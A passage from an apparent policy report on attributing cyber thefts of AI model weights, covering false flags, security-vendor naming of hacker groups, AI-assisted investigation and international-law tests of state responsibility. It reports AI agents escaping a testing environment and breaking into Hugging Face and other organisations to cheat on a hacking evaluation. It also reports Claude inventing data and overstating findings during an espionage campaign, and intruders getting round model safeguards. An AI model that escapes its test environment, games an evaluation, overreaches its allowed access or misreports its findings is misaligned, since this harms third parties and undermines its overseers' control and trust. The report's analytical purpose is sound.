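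Weinberg chose the simulated groups' habits himself, using published profiles as a guide, so the simulation can show that a method fails when groups behave as he assumed, but not that real groups behave that way. He acknowledges that the data are synthetic and that real investigators may face a group nobody has seen before. He also suggests adding the victim's industry, fuller working patterns and reused infrastructure, all of which human investigators already consider.

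### Olympic Destroyer

A false flag is evidence planted to make one actor's operation look like another's. The best-known case in cyber attribution began on 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disabled the organisers' Wi-Fi and official website, so some spectators could not print their tickets.

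Within days, security companies had found similarities to the work of hackers from three countries. Some of the code looked like that of Chinese groups. The malware spread and destroyed data in ways that resembled NotPetya, an earlier Russian attack. Other parts, including a file name and the method of wiping files, resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group. North Korea was also the host country's obvious enemy.

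In March 2018 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, concluded that someone had copied the strongest clue pointing to North Korea from a known Lazarus program to mislead investigators. The clue was the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in each program, listing the tools that built it. Kaspersky's researchers found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping program exactly matched the one in the Lazarus program. They then found that the header didn't fit the wiping program. It pointed to a Microsoft tool from 1998, but the program contained code from a version released in 2010.

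An exact match is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the likelihood ratio would be very large if coincidence were the only alternative to Lazarus. But an impostor who wanted to blame Lazarus would produce the same match on purpose, which brings the ratio close to 1. Analysts therefore have to consider an impostor, particularly when a clue is well known or easy to copy. They can also look for contradictions between the parts of the evidence an operator can choose and the parts the operator may have overlooked, as Kaspersky did.

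Exposing the forgery showed that this clue was worthless, but it did not clear North Korea or anyone else. Adamov and Carlsson say Sandworm was identified through mistakes such as reusing infrastructure. Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm* (2019) describes how Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, started with a malicious document connected with the Olympic attack. He compared it with similar documents, traced the servers they contacted, and found a domain that hackers had also used against American election officials in 2016. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer.

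WhisperGate involved a cruder false flag. The attackers posed as Polish hackers and left messages on Ukrainian government websites in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish. Such a clue is unlikely to fool an intelligence service for long, but The Cipher Brief argues that it may still be effective. If the public comes to doubt every attribution, a government will find it harder to win support for a response. An accuser should therefore be ready to explain the clues that point to someone else.

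### Security companies and their names for groups

Much of this evidence reaches governments through private companies. These companies investigate break-ins for victims and collect data from their software on customers' computers, so they can compare intrusions that no single victim would know were related. Mandiant's APT1 report, which made the practice famous, traced attacks on 141 organisations to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai and published more than 3,000 indicators that other defenders could look for in their own networks. A year later the United States charged five officers from that unit.

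The companies also have commercial interests. According to *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), vendors often include their reports in subscriptions costing six figures, and what a report covers depends on the research team's visibility, position and incentives. The paper also criticizes the industry's obsession with attribution, which it says is driven partly by customers who are eager to accuse someone. A company with many clients in Europe and few in Africa will see more of the groups that attack Europe. A government should therefore ask what a company could observe, as well as what it concluded.

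The names in these reports confuse outsiders because security companies name the same groups differently. CrowdStrike uses an animal for each country, so a Bear is Russian, a Panda Chinese and a Kitten Iranian. Mandiant uses numbers. The group CrowdStrike calls Fancy Bear is APT28 to Mandiant and Sofacy to Kaspersky. The hackers of Unit 29155 have at least twelve names, including Cadet Blizzard at Microsoft and Nascent Ursa at Palo Alto Networks.

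A translation table would not fully solve the problem, because the names may not cover the same activity. Each company groups the intrusions it has seen that seem related, and Curated Intelligence points out that there is no standard way of doing this. One company may combine two sets of intrusions because they share malware, while another keeps them apart because the victims differ. Filigran's *Clarifying Threat Intelligence Concepts* calls such a group an intrusion set and distinguishes it from the organisation behind it. APT28, for example, is an intrusion set, and the GRU is an organisation. Companies can therefore name a pattern of activity long before anyone knows who is responsible.

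Mismatched names also make it easy to count evidence twice. Suppose one company blames the theft of a model on a group it names after an animal, and another blames a group it identifies by a number. Officials might think the companies disagree when both mean the same people. If officials realise that both names refer to the same group, they might treat the reports as independent confirmation, even if both companies analysed the same file from the same server. Before adding the second report to the case, officials need to ask each company which intrusions it included under the name and where it got its evidence.

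## How AI changes the evidence

Investigators now use language models to search logs and compare an attack with earlier ones. Intruders now use AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a long series of tasks with little supervision. An agent leaves different traces than a person does.

### AI as an investigator's tool

The most obvious use of AI is sorting evidence. In July 2026 an intruder entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that screens the company's security alerts helped spot the intrusion by connecting several alerts. The company then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents built a timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage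 from decoys. By the company's own estimate, this took hours instead of days.

Models can also help investigators compare code. Malware usually reaches them as machine instructions, which take people a long time to read. A model can describe what each part does, so an analyst can look for parts that work like an older program even if the programmer has renamed or rearranged everything. Hugging Face used a model to decipher most of the intruder's encrypted commands, according to the later timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

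Matching an intrusion to a known group takes several steps. In an example from *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), analysts compare network logs with lists of servers that attackers have used before, retrieve earlier reports on those servers, and then attribute the reuse of servers tied to the QakBot malware to a group called TA577. A language model can do each step, but a mistake in an early one carries through to the attribution.

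Two papers measured how often AI models identify the right culprit. *AURA* (2025) tested whether four commercial models could pick the right group from more than 150 known ones and, separately, the right country. *CyLens* (2025) compared general models with smaller ones its developers had trained for threat intelligence.

| Test | Model | What it had to name | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AURA* | GPT-4o | Group | 63.33% |
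| *AURA* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Country | 83.33% |
| *CyLens* | GPT-4o | Threat actor | 40.31% |
| *CyLens* | CyLens-1B (specialised) | Threat actor | 79.52% |
| *CyLens* | CyLens-8B (specialised) | Threat actor | 83.74% |

GPT-4o scored 63% on one test and 40% on the other, so an accuracy figure depends heavily on the test. The *AURA* scores equal 19/30 and 25/30, which would fit a test of only 30 cases. On a test that small, chance could easily move the 63% by nine points either way.

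The country scores look better, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first two guesses always included the right country, but there are far fewer countries than groups to choose from. *AURA* also credits the model's "strong alignment with geopolitical patterns in threat data", which should worry a government. A model that has learned who usually attacks whom may name the usual enemy, as Rid and Buchanan's imaginary Saudi investigators did. Planted evidence pointing to that enemy would probably mislead it.

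Real threat reports are harder for language models than test questions. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models on 350 published reports about known groups, averaging 3,009 words. Earlier studies had claimed high accuracy, including 89% for extracting indicators of compromise, but they used texts roughly a hundredth as long. The models did poorly on the full reports, even though the reports dated from 2020 or earlier and were probably in the models' training data.

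*Uncovering Vulnerabilities* found that models also make errors when sources disagree about a group or an indicator. Asking a model to check its own work helps little, because models tend to rationalise their answers and miss contradictions. The paper's simple defences, each designed for a particular kind of failure, consistently reduced the errors.

The models in the table and these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are far more capable, so the scores probably understate what investigators can now do. But a better model can't make a clue that fits several groups identify just one, and Saha and colleagues found that most recorded groups have no unique behaviour.

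Hugging Face first sent its logs to leading commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs inside the company. An American laboratory could do the same after a suspected Chinese theft, but it should expect questions about why it used a Chinese model to analyse the evidence. Repeating the analysis with a second model would be a sensible precaution.

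### Clues that an agent hides

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an espionage campaign in which a group it called GTG-1002 used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, often making several requests a second. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator worked for two to ten minutes.

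Working hours are much weaker evidence in such a case, because an agent can work while its operators sleep. The human approvals may still follow office hours, but Anthropic counted perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion, and a victim may not be able to tell from its own logs which actions followed a human decision. The AI provider is better placed to tell, because the operators' instructions pass through its service.

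An agent also hides its operator's writing style and personal habits, because it writes the code and working notes, and the operator's spelling mistakes and favourite shortcuts may never reach the victim's network. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that any security tester might use. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found that unrelated criminals and state-backed spies had independently built similar operations around Claude Code. Two intrusions may therefore look alike because both intruders use the same product. Agents could also make false flags easier, since an agent can imitate another group's habits for weeks without anyone having to work nights.

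### Skill as a sign of a state

A difficult intrusion used to be evidence of a state's involvement, because few others had the people to carry it out. Joshua Saxe, technology chief of the security company Abundant Security, says that until last year only a few thousand people were expert at finding the kind of software flaw involved in a break-in at OpenAI. Robert McMillan reported the break-in for the Wall Street Journal in September 2026, and Mint republished the Journal's text as *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*.

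In July three researchers from a start-up called Hacktron AI used Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account. They were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. From the account they could read files in the company's private code repository, which people familiar with it described as holding OpenAI's algorithmic secrets. The researchers stopped when they realised the data was sensitive. OpenAI said its own review had found "limited reads" of the repository.

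According to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, the break-in took an agent a few days and the researchers a few hours. It was part of a two-month project that also found flaws in systems at Slack, Zoom and Meta. The whole project cost less than $3,000 in AI use. OpenAI paid the team $6,500.

The Hacktron team were professionals using a version of Claude reserved for vetted security specialists, although the security company ThreatDown says criminals sell access to such accounts for as little as $800. *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, 张's Chinese account of the Journal's story, reports that Hacktron's technology chief, Mohan Pedhapati, described the team as three ordinary people with AI subscriptions, which understates their skill and access. They did not steal a model, since the repository isn't thought to contain OpenAI's weights, and they never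 had to move terabytes out of a network unnoticed. The case shows that a small private team can get inside a leading AI company, which is only part of what stealing a model's weights would require.

AI makes an intruder's skill weaker evidence that a state was responsible. Suppose that 80% of state intrusions and 10% of all others reach a certain level of skill. The likelihood ratio is 8, so an investigator who starts with even odds ends up 89% sure that a state was responsible. If AI raises the 10% to 40%, the ratio drops to 2 and the probability to 67%. These figures are invented, but real ratios will also fall as AI tools spread.

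Novices have benefited too. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who often gave only vague instructions and let the agents find weaknesses and write the attack code. After studying many such cases, Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, found that novices could build working malicious tools but had trouble improving them, while experts produced far more sophisticated results. Investigators can therefore still use skill to tell amateurs from professionals, but it no longer works very well for telling professionals from states.

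The use of AI doesn't rule out state involvement either. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* mentions an AI-run attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026 by hackers linked to China.

### Prompts, agent logs and account records

An intruder who uses an AI agent has to give it instructions, and Talos points out that coding agents leave prompt logs on the computers that run them. Investigators who gain access to an intruder's server may find those instructions, the agent's replies and the files containing the intruder's standing orders.

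The novice who attacked 14 companies left more than 1,000 agent sessions on a server, where researchers at the security firm OALABS found them. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that the logs revealed his identity and his location in Addis Ababa. Talos judged with medium confidence that another operator spoke French. He wrote his working notes in French, and his instruction file recorded that he dictated to the agent in French.

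Prompts can also reveal a motive, which attack code rarely does, because an operator may have to state one to get useful work from an agent. If a prompt told the agent to find the weights of a named model, investigators would know that the operator had set out to steal them.

These logs can contain false claims. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic also found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that didn't work. If an entry reports that an agent copied a laboratory's weights, investigators therefore need to check it against the access logs and the records of outbound traffic.

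The AI provider has its own records, which usually include an account's registration and payment details and the network addresses that connected to it, and often include the prompts. Some providers now run standing investigations of misuse. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group labels for Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse.

These records can still lead to the wrong person. Check Point describes Bissa Scanner, a criminal operation that collected stolen access keys for AI services. An attack made with a stolen key looks like the work of the customer who owns the key. Account records may also fail to identify anyone. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies, and investigators recovered 1,088 of the operator's prompts and the 5,317 commands that the AI ran in response. Particle.news' *Researchers* reports that two AI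 companies had disabled accounts tied to the operation, but the investigators still called the operator unknown.

An intruder can avoid creating these records by running an open-weight model on private computers. Check Point found criminals recommending this to one another to escape monitoring. A foreign intelligence service could easily do the same.

### What Anthropic published about GTG-1002

GTG-1002 is the best-known case of an AI provider using its own records to blame a state. Anthropic detected the group's espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it with Claude's help. The full report and its web summary are both titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The full report calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving a confidence level, but the summary says Anthropic made this judgement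 with "high confidence".

Neither document explains why Anthropic thinks the group was Chinese or what connected it to a government. They describe how the operators used Claude, but give no server addresses, file hashes or other indicators of compromise. Check Point says that independent researchers disputed the disclosure for this reason, and that only Anthropic's monitoring of its own service had detected the activity. Without indicators, other companies could not search their networks for the same intruder or compare GTG-1002 with groups they already tracked.

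The published details don't identify China by themselves. Many governments would want to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and foreign agencies, and the tools were common. According to the report, evidence suggests the group passed its access to other teams, as a large intelligence service or a criminal gang that sells access might do. The day after publishing the summary, Anthropic corrected its claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake was about the attack's speed, not the culprit, but outsiders had no data they could have used to catch it.

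The attribution may still be right. Account records could provide strong evidence, and a company has reasons not to publish them, including protecting customers' privacy and not showing intruders how it detects them. Anthropic says it notified the authorities, who may have seen more than the public did. A government that wanted to act on the finding would need to examine the records itself, because a company's "high confidence" is only a statement of what the company believes.

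### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July 2026 and reported it to law enforcement. The company was sure that an AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion but did not know which model the agent used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safety limits someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no such limits. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still named no culprit.

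OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents that day and said so publicly on 21 July. Two of its models had left a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test of their hacking ability, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and the other was unreleased. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) confirms that Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's responsibility only that week.

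Hugging Face could have worked out a good deal on its own. Its later reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of more than 160 an hour for four and a half days, which suggested automation. By 16 July the company had also noticed that the agent seemed to be built on software for security research. The reconstruction identifies some of the actions as "evaluation submissions", answers handed in to a test. An investigator who recognised them could reasonably have suspected a model under evaluation, and so an AI developer or a testing company. But nothing Hugging Face has described would have shown which one, or ruled out a thief using the test software.

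The older clues would have suggested the wrong culprit. The intruder was skilled, worked over a weekend, appeared to use decoys and had chosen a company at the centre of the AI industry. A government that wanted a suspect on 16 July could easily have settled on a foreign intelligence service. Hugging Face named nobody, which was right given its evidence. The operator turned out to be an American company that had no sponsor and had not meant to attack anyone.

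OpenAI held the decisive records but was slow to recognise its own role. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI confirmed this role about ten days after the intrusion. The contents page of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe, but they evidently did not stop the test. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on 26 August, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

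Outsiders also brought other incidents to light:

- On 28 July the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, revealed that OpenAI's agent had hacked one of its customers during the same episode. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) credits him, not OpenAI, with the disclosure.
- Hacktron's researchers told OpenAI about their own break-in. The Journal's account gives no sign that OpenAI had noticed it first.
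- In September researchers said that OpenAI's agents had apparently probed Hugging Face as early as May, according to a headline in Wallstreetcn, the Chinese outlet that carried Pedhapati's remarks. They called it a warning sign of the July attack.

Outsiders spoke publicly first in the Modal and May cases, but that does not prove OpenAI didn't know. Victims can be even slower than developers to notice an intrusion. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, and *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the organisations had not noticed. Before blaming a state for an intrusion by an AI agent, investigators should therefore ask the large AI developers, including the victim if it is one, to search their own records for the servers and times involved. A developer's denial is weak evidence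 if it has not done this search.

### Which side gains more

AI helps investigators work out what happened much more than it helps them name the people responsible. A victim using AI can reconstruct thousands of actions in hours, which speeds up technical attribution and leaves less time for logs to expire. But Hugging Face had an unusually full record of the intrusion and still needed OpenAI to say whose agents had carried it out.

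On balance, AI probably makes careless intruders easier to identify. They used to leave a few traces in malware, and now they may leave a thousand AI conversations on an unprotected server. But Check Point found that every operation it had documented was exposed by an intruder's mistake or a provider's monitoring, and none by the victim's own defences. Its researchers call the attribution gap "structural" because an operator who avoids mistakes and runs a private model may remain unidentified.

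A capable intelligence service stealing a frontier model would try to be that operator. It might fail. If Anthropic is right about GTG-1002, at least one state-backed group was willing to run its espionage through an American company's service. When a thief does this, the United States has an advantage because its courts can order the provider to hand over its records. It loses that advantage if the thief uses a provider in an uncooperative country or runs a model on its own machines. A successful theft makes running a model privately easier, because the thief can use the stolen model for the next intrusion without leaving a record at any AI company.

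## Linking the operator to a government

Suppose investigators identify the man who copied a laboratory's model weights, and he works for a private security company in Chengdu that sells hacking services, mainly to police and intelligence offices. Few investigations get that far, but the investigators still wouldn't know whether a government was responsible for the theft. The company may have been filling a government order, hoping to find a buyer later, or working for a rival AI developer.

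The FBI's March 2025 public warning, *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks*, describes formal and informal connections between the Chinese government and hackers. Some of the companies involved also advertise legitimate security services. An informal connection may leave no contract for investigators to find.

### Healey's spectrum of state responsibility

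In *Beyond Attribution* (2012), Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed holding nations responsible for major attacks that came from their territory or that their citizens carried out. He argued that policymakers often need to know "who is to blame?" more than "who did it?" He thought analysts were wrong to start with the attacking machines, because working upwards from them rarely succeeds. He used "attribution fixation" for the belief that nobody can blame a country until forensics has identified those machines.

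Healey's scale divides government involvement into ten levels. The last column gives the evidence that would place a theft of weights at each level.

| Level | What the government does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibited | Forbids such attacks and helps stop this one | Prompt arrests or seizures of servers |
| 2. Prohibited but inadequate | Cooperates but can't stop it | A real investigation that failed for lack of skill or powers |
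| 3. Ignored | Knows about it but won't act | A specific warning that officials received, and their means to act on it |
| 4. Encouraged | Urges attackers on as a matter of policy | Official praise or rewards for such thefts |
| 5. Shaped | Gives the attackers some support | Money, tools or training that came from officials |
| 6. Coordinated | Suggests targets, timing or other details | Messages between officials and operators before or during the theft |
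| 7. Ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf | An order naming the target, dated before the theft |
| 8. Rogue-conducted | Loses control of members of its own forces, who attack | The officers' identities, and signs that their superiors had not approved |
| 9. Executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control | The officers' identities, and their orders |
| 10. Integrated | Combines its own forces with outsiders | Servers, staff or plans that both groups shared |

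The scale is still in use, and a paper by the European think tank interface cites levels 4 to 10. The scale's order doesn't always match the degree of blame, since a government that orders a theft (level 7) seems more at fault than one whose officers disobey it (level 8).

Blaming countries for whatever comes from their territory could also punish a country where a foreign thief had only rented a server. Healey's lower levels partly address this objection, because a government that learns of the server and helps the victim has shown that it belongs at level 1 or 2.

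### The legal tests

A government claiming a breach of international law has to meet stricter tests. These come from the articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but Chen and colleagues find that courts and governments treat the rules on attribution as customary law, which binds states anyway. Under these rules, the actions of private people do not normally count as acts of the state.

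Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as its ministries, armed forces, police and intelligence services. A junior officer in a provincial police bureau counts as much as a minister. A company can also count if it depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy, which might describe a front that an intelligence service set up and runs. State ownership alone does not make an AI developer an organ. Under Article 7, a state still answers for officials who exceed their orders while acting in an official capacity, but not for an officer who steals model weights purely for private gain.

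Article 5 covers non-state bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Chen and colleagues give the example of an internet provider that the law requires to carry out surveillance. The authority can come from a contract, but the body must be exercising it at the time of the act. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support intelligence work. That probably doesn't bring every Chinese company under Article 5, because a general duty to help is not a grant of governmental authority.

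Hackers for hire are more likely to fall under Article 8, which covers people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough. An instruction can be brief, but it must cover the operation in question, and the state is not responsible for a hacker who clearly goes beyond it. The meaning of direction is less settled, though Chen and colleagues describe it as continuing guidance without express orders. In Lin's example of the Russian dinner, Ivan's complaint about a facility in San Francisco would probably not count as instruction or direction, since he didn't ask for anything or give any guidance afterwards.

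Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges that conduct and adopts it as its own. In 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had approved it and decided to continue it.

Chen and colleagues read Article 11 as requiring a clear and explicit statement from the highest level of government, so approving of a hack or quietly benefiting from it is not enough. *Attribution*, a collection of national positions from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, quotes the Irish government's looser view that support, approval or acquiescence might show that a state had taken ownership of an operation. On that view, a ministry that used a stolen model and ignored every protest might have adopted the theft.

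### Effective control

Lawyers disagree most about what "control" means in Article 8. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this support made everything the contras did an act of the United States.

The Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras but not for all of their conduct. The contras could have committed their abuses without American control, however much they depended on American money. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. For a cyber operation, that means the power to start, direct and stop it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a state that secretly hires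 a software company to hide malicious code in a popular program, oversees the work and makes sure the program reaches the intended targets.

The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in the *Tadić* case in 1999, asking whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of Bosnian Serb forces. To meet this test, Yugoslavia had to help plan and supervise the forces' general military activity as well as finance and equip them, but it did not have to direct each operation. However, the tribunal was trying an individual and needed to decide whether the war was international, not whether a state was responsible for a particular crime. The International Court of Justice kept to the effective control test in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide.

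Supporters of the looser *Tadić* test argue that governments can otherwise keep their involvement with hackers just short of effective control, and so benefit from the hacking without being held responsible. But the looser test could make a state responsible for operations that it neither ordered nor knew about. It also fits hackers badly because the tribunal designed it for organised armed groups. Many hacker collectives are too loosely organised to meet it, and a hacking company is organised but not armed.

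Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway have expressly chosen effective control as the test for cyber operations. Germany also requires control over a specific operation or set of operations, but says the state need not understand every technical detail. Chen and colleagues think overall control could one day become a special rule for cyber operations, but that it is too early to say it has. An accuser without proof of instructions or direction will therefore probably have to prove effective control.

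### When a government only knew

A government can know about a theft, and even approve of it, without having run it. Chen and colleagues conclude that tolerating hackers, sheltering them or giving them money and tools does not meet Article 8. The "government awareness" alleged in the American dispute with China over distillation would therefore not make a company's conduct an act of the Chinese state.

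The victim's government could instead claim that the other state failed to exercise due diligence. This claim concerns the state's own inaction, so the accuser doesn't have to prove that the hackers worked for that state. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. The Court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships.

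If model weights were stolen, the accuser would allege that the thieves operated from the state's territory, and that its officials knew and could reasonably have acted but did not. A dated warning listing the servers would be good evidence, especially if the servers kept running for weeks afterwards. A state that made a reasonable effort to stop the theft and failed would have a defence.

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. The Netherlands says it does. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general legal obligation, which would make it awkward for the United States to accuse China of breaching one.

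The accuser must also show that the theft violated its rights under international law. interface cites the view that spying for national security is "an implicitly, if begrudgingly, accepted state practice". If that is right, an intelligence service's theft of weights might be attributable to a state without being unlawful.

### The i-Soon indictments

On 5 March 2025 American prosecutors unsealed charges against 12 Chinese nationals. Eight worked for i-Soon, a private hacking company that at times had more than 100 employees. Two were officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police. The last two, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, belonged to a hacking group called APT27. The charges remain allegations, and none of the defendants was in custody when prosecutors announced them.

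The tests have to be applied to each of i-Soon's hacks separately. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* says that i-Soon carried out some hacks at the direct request of the police or the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and others on its own initiative, selling or trying to sell the data afterwards. The indictment's general claim that i-Soon hacked "at the direction of, and in close coordination with" both agencies therefore doesn't establish that all of its hacking meets Article 8.

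| Alleged conduct | Test | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Two police officers direct hacks | Article 4 | Yes, for the officers' own conduct |
| i-Soon hacks a victim at a ministry's request | Article 8 | Yes, if the request covered that victim |
| i-Soon hacks on its own initiative and later sells the data to a ministry | Article 8 | No |
| A ministry buys the data from such a hack | Article 11 | Probably not, unless the state openly adopts the hack |
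| i-Soon regularly supplies government agencies | Article 5 | No, unless a law or contract gave it public powers |
| Yin and Zhou steal data to sell to various customers | Article 8 | No, unless a state customer ordered the theft |

The allegations about the two officers are the most useful for attribution. Prosecutors accused them of assigning some of the targets, according to *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors* (Tucker and Kang, 2025). *US Charges 12 Chinese Hackers, Intelligence Officials for Massive Hacking Campaign* (NTD, 2025) describes one example from the indictment, an attack that Wang Liyu, an officer in Chengdu, allegedly directed in December 2016. NTD is a sister outlet of The Epoch Times, which says it was one of the victims.

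The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) says that i-Soon sold or offered data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. An order from any of these bureaus would count as an order from China, even if nobody in Beijing knew about it. A president considering sanctions might still want to know whether the national leadership had approved it.

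The looser control test would not clearly cover the hacks i-Soon did on its own initiative. The ministries paid the company, but the accuser would also have to show that they helped plan its work in general. Any training seems to have come from the company rather than the ministries, since prosecutors say i-Soon taught police officers how to hack.

Strong evidence about an operator can leave the sponsor unclear. The published allegations against Yin support blaming him for the break-in at the US Treasury in late 2024, but they don't show that a ministry ordered it. Prosecutors linked him to the break-in because the servers involved belonged to an account that he and his associates had set up. The Justice Department also says that he and Zhou wanted money, and that only some of their customers had connections to the Chinese government or military. Zhou sold some of Yin's stolen data through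 i-Soon, so a ministry could have received it without dealing with Yin.

Another U.S. Department of Justice indictment concerns Hainan Xiandun, a company whose hackers were known to researchers as APT40. It alleges much closer supervision, with provincial state security officers who "oversaw and directed" the company's activities. If prosecutors proved that the officers had supervised particular intrusions, those intrusions would probably meet the test in Article 8.

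American prosecutors don't have to meet the international tests. They charged the i-Soon defendants with conspiracy to commit computer intrusions and wire fraud, charges that don't require proof that China is legally responsible. Germany says criminal findings can help establish a state's responsibility, but warns that the legal criteria differ. It also says European Union sanctions on a person or company are not by themselves an attribution to a state. It is sensible to treat American sanctions on companies such as Integrity Technology Group with similar caution.

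### Contracts, payments and leaked files

A contract is most useful if it names a target and predates the hack. One that promises only "information services" shows that the company had a customer but not what the customer wanted.

Payments are easier to misread. i-Soon allegedly charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, but a ministry could have paid that price for an inbox it had requested or for one that i-Soon had already opened and was offering for sale. Investigators need to know when the ministry first asked for the inbox. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, i-Soon's executives expected annual revenue of about $75 million by 2025, but that revenue could also have come from both requested and unrequested break-ins.

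Leaked files can supply the missing dates. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of pages of i-Soon's internal documents online, including contracts, sales presentations and staff chats. Such files may show what officials asked for, which a victim's logs almost never do. But the person who leaks them chooses what to include and may alter it, and companies exaggerate in their sales material. i-Soon advertised a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", a stock of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, but the advertisement doesn't prove that the company used any of them.

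Investigators should compare leaked files with records that the leaker could not have seen. If a leaked message dated 3 May orders a break-in at a laboratory, and the laboratory's unpublished logs show the first attempt on 5 May, each record supports the other.

### A stolen model in a company's hands

If a provenance test matches the stolen weights to a model at a private AI company in another country, investigators need to establish when that country's government became involved.

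To show that the government ordered the theft, investigators would look for an official's request for the weights from before the break-in. Evidence from the operation itself could also be enough. An officer who chose which files to copy and could call the thieves off would probably have had effective control. A national plan to lead the world in AI would not count as an order, because it contains no instruction to steal.

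If officials first heard of the weights after the theft, the government may only have bought them. An invoice or records of the files arriving at a ministry's data centre would support this. The purchase would be the state's own act, because a ministry is a state organ, but it would not make the earlier theft an act of the state.

Standing offers are harder to classify. If a ministry offered several companies $5 million for the weights of a named model, and one company stole them, the accuser could reasonably call the offer an instruction. A general promise to pay for useful foreign technology would be closer to encouragement, which does not meet Article 8.

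The government may also have known about the theft without ordering it or buying the weights. An intercepted report to a minister could prove that the minister knew. Unless officials had also helped run the operation, the accuser could claim only that the state had failed in its duty of due diligence, and would still have to show that officials could have acted against the theft.

The company may not have been involved in the theft. An intelligence service could steal the weights and give them to a favoured developer without saying where they came from. The theft would be an act of the state under Article 4, but the company's files might hold no record of it. The evidence would have to come from the laboratory's logs, the servers that received the weights and intelligence about the service.

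## Saying how sure the analysts are

By this stage the analysts suspect a particular operator and sponsor, but have some doubt about both. A minister has to know how large the doubt is and where it comes from, and intelligence services use two scales to explain this. A probability term, such as "likely", gives the chance that a judgement is true. A confidence level (low, moderate or high) rates how sound the evidence behind the judgement is. A judgement can be made with high confidence without being very probable, though readers often assume that "high confidence" means "very probable".

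### Probability terms

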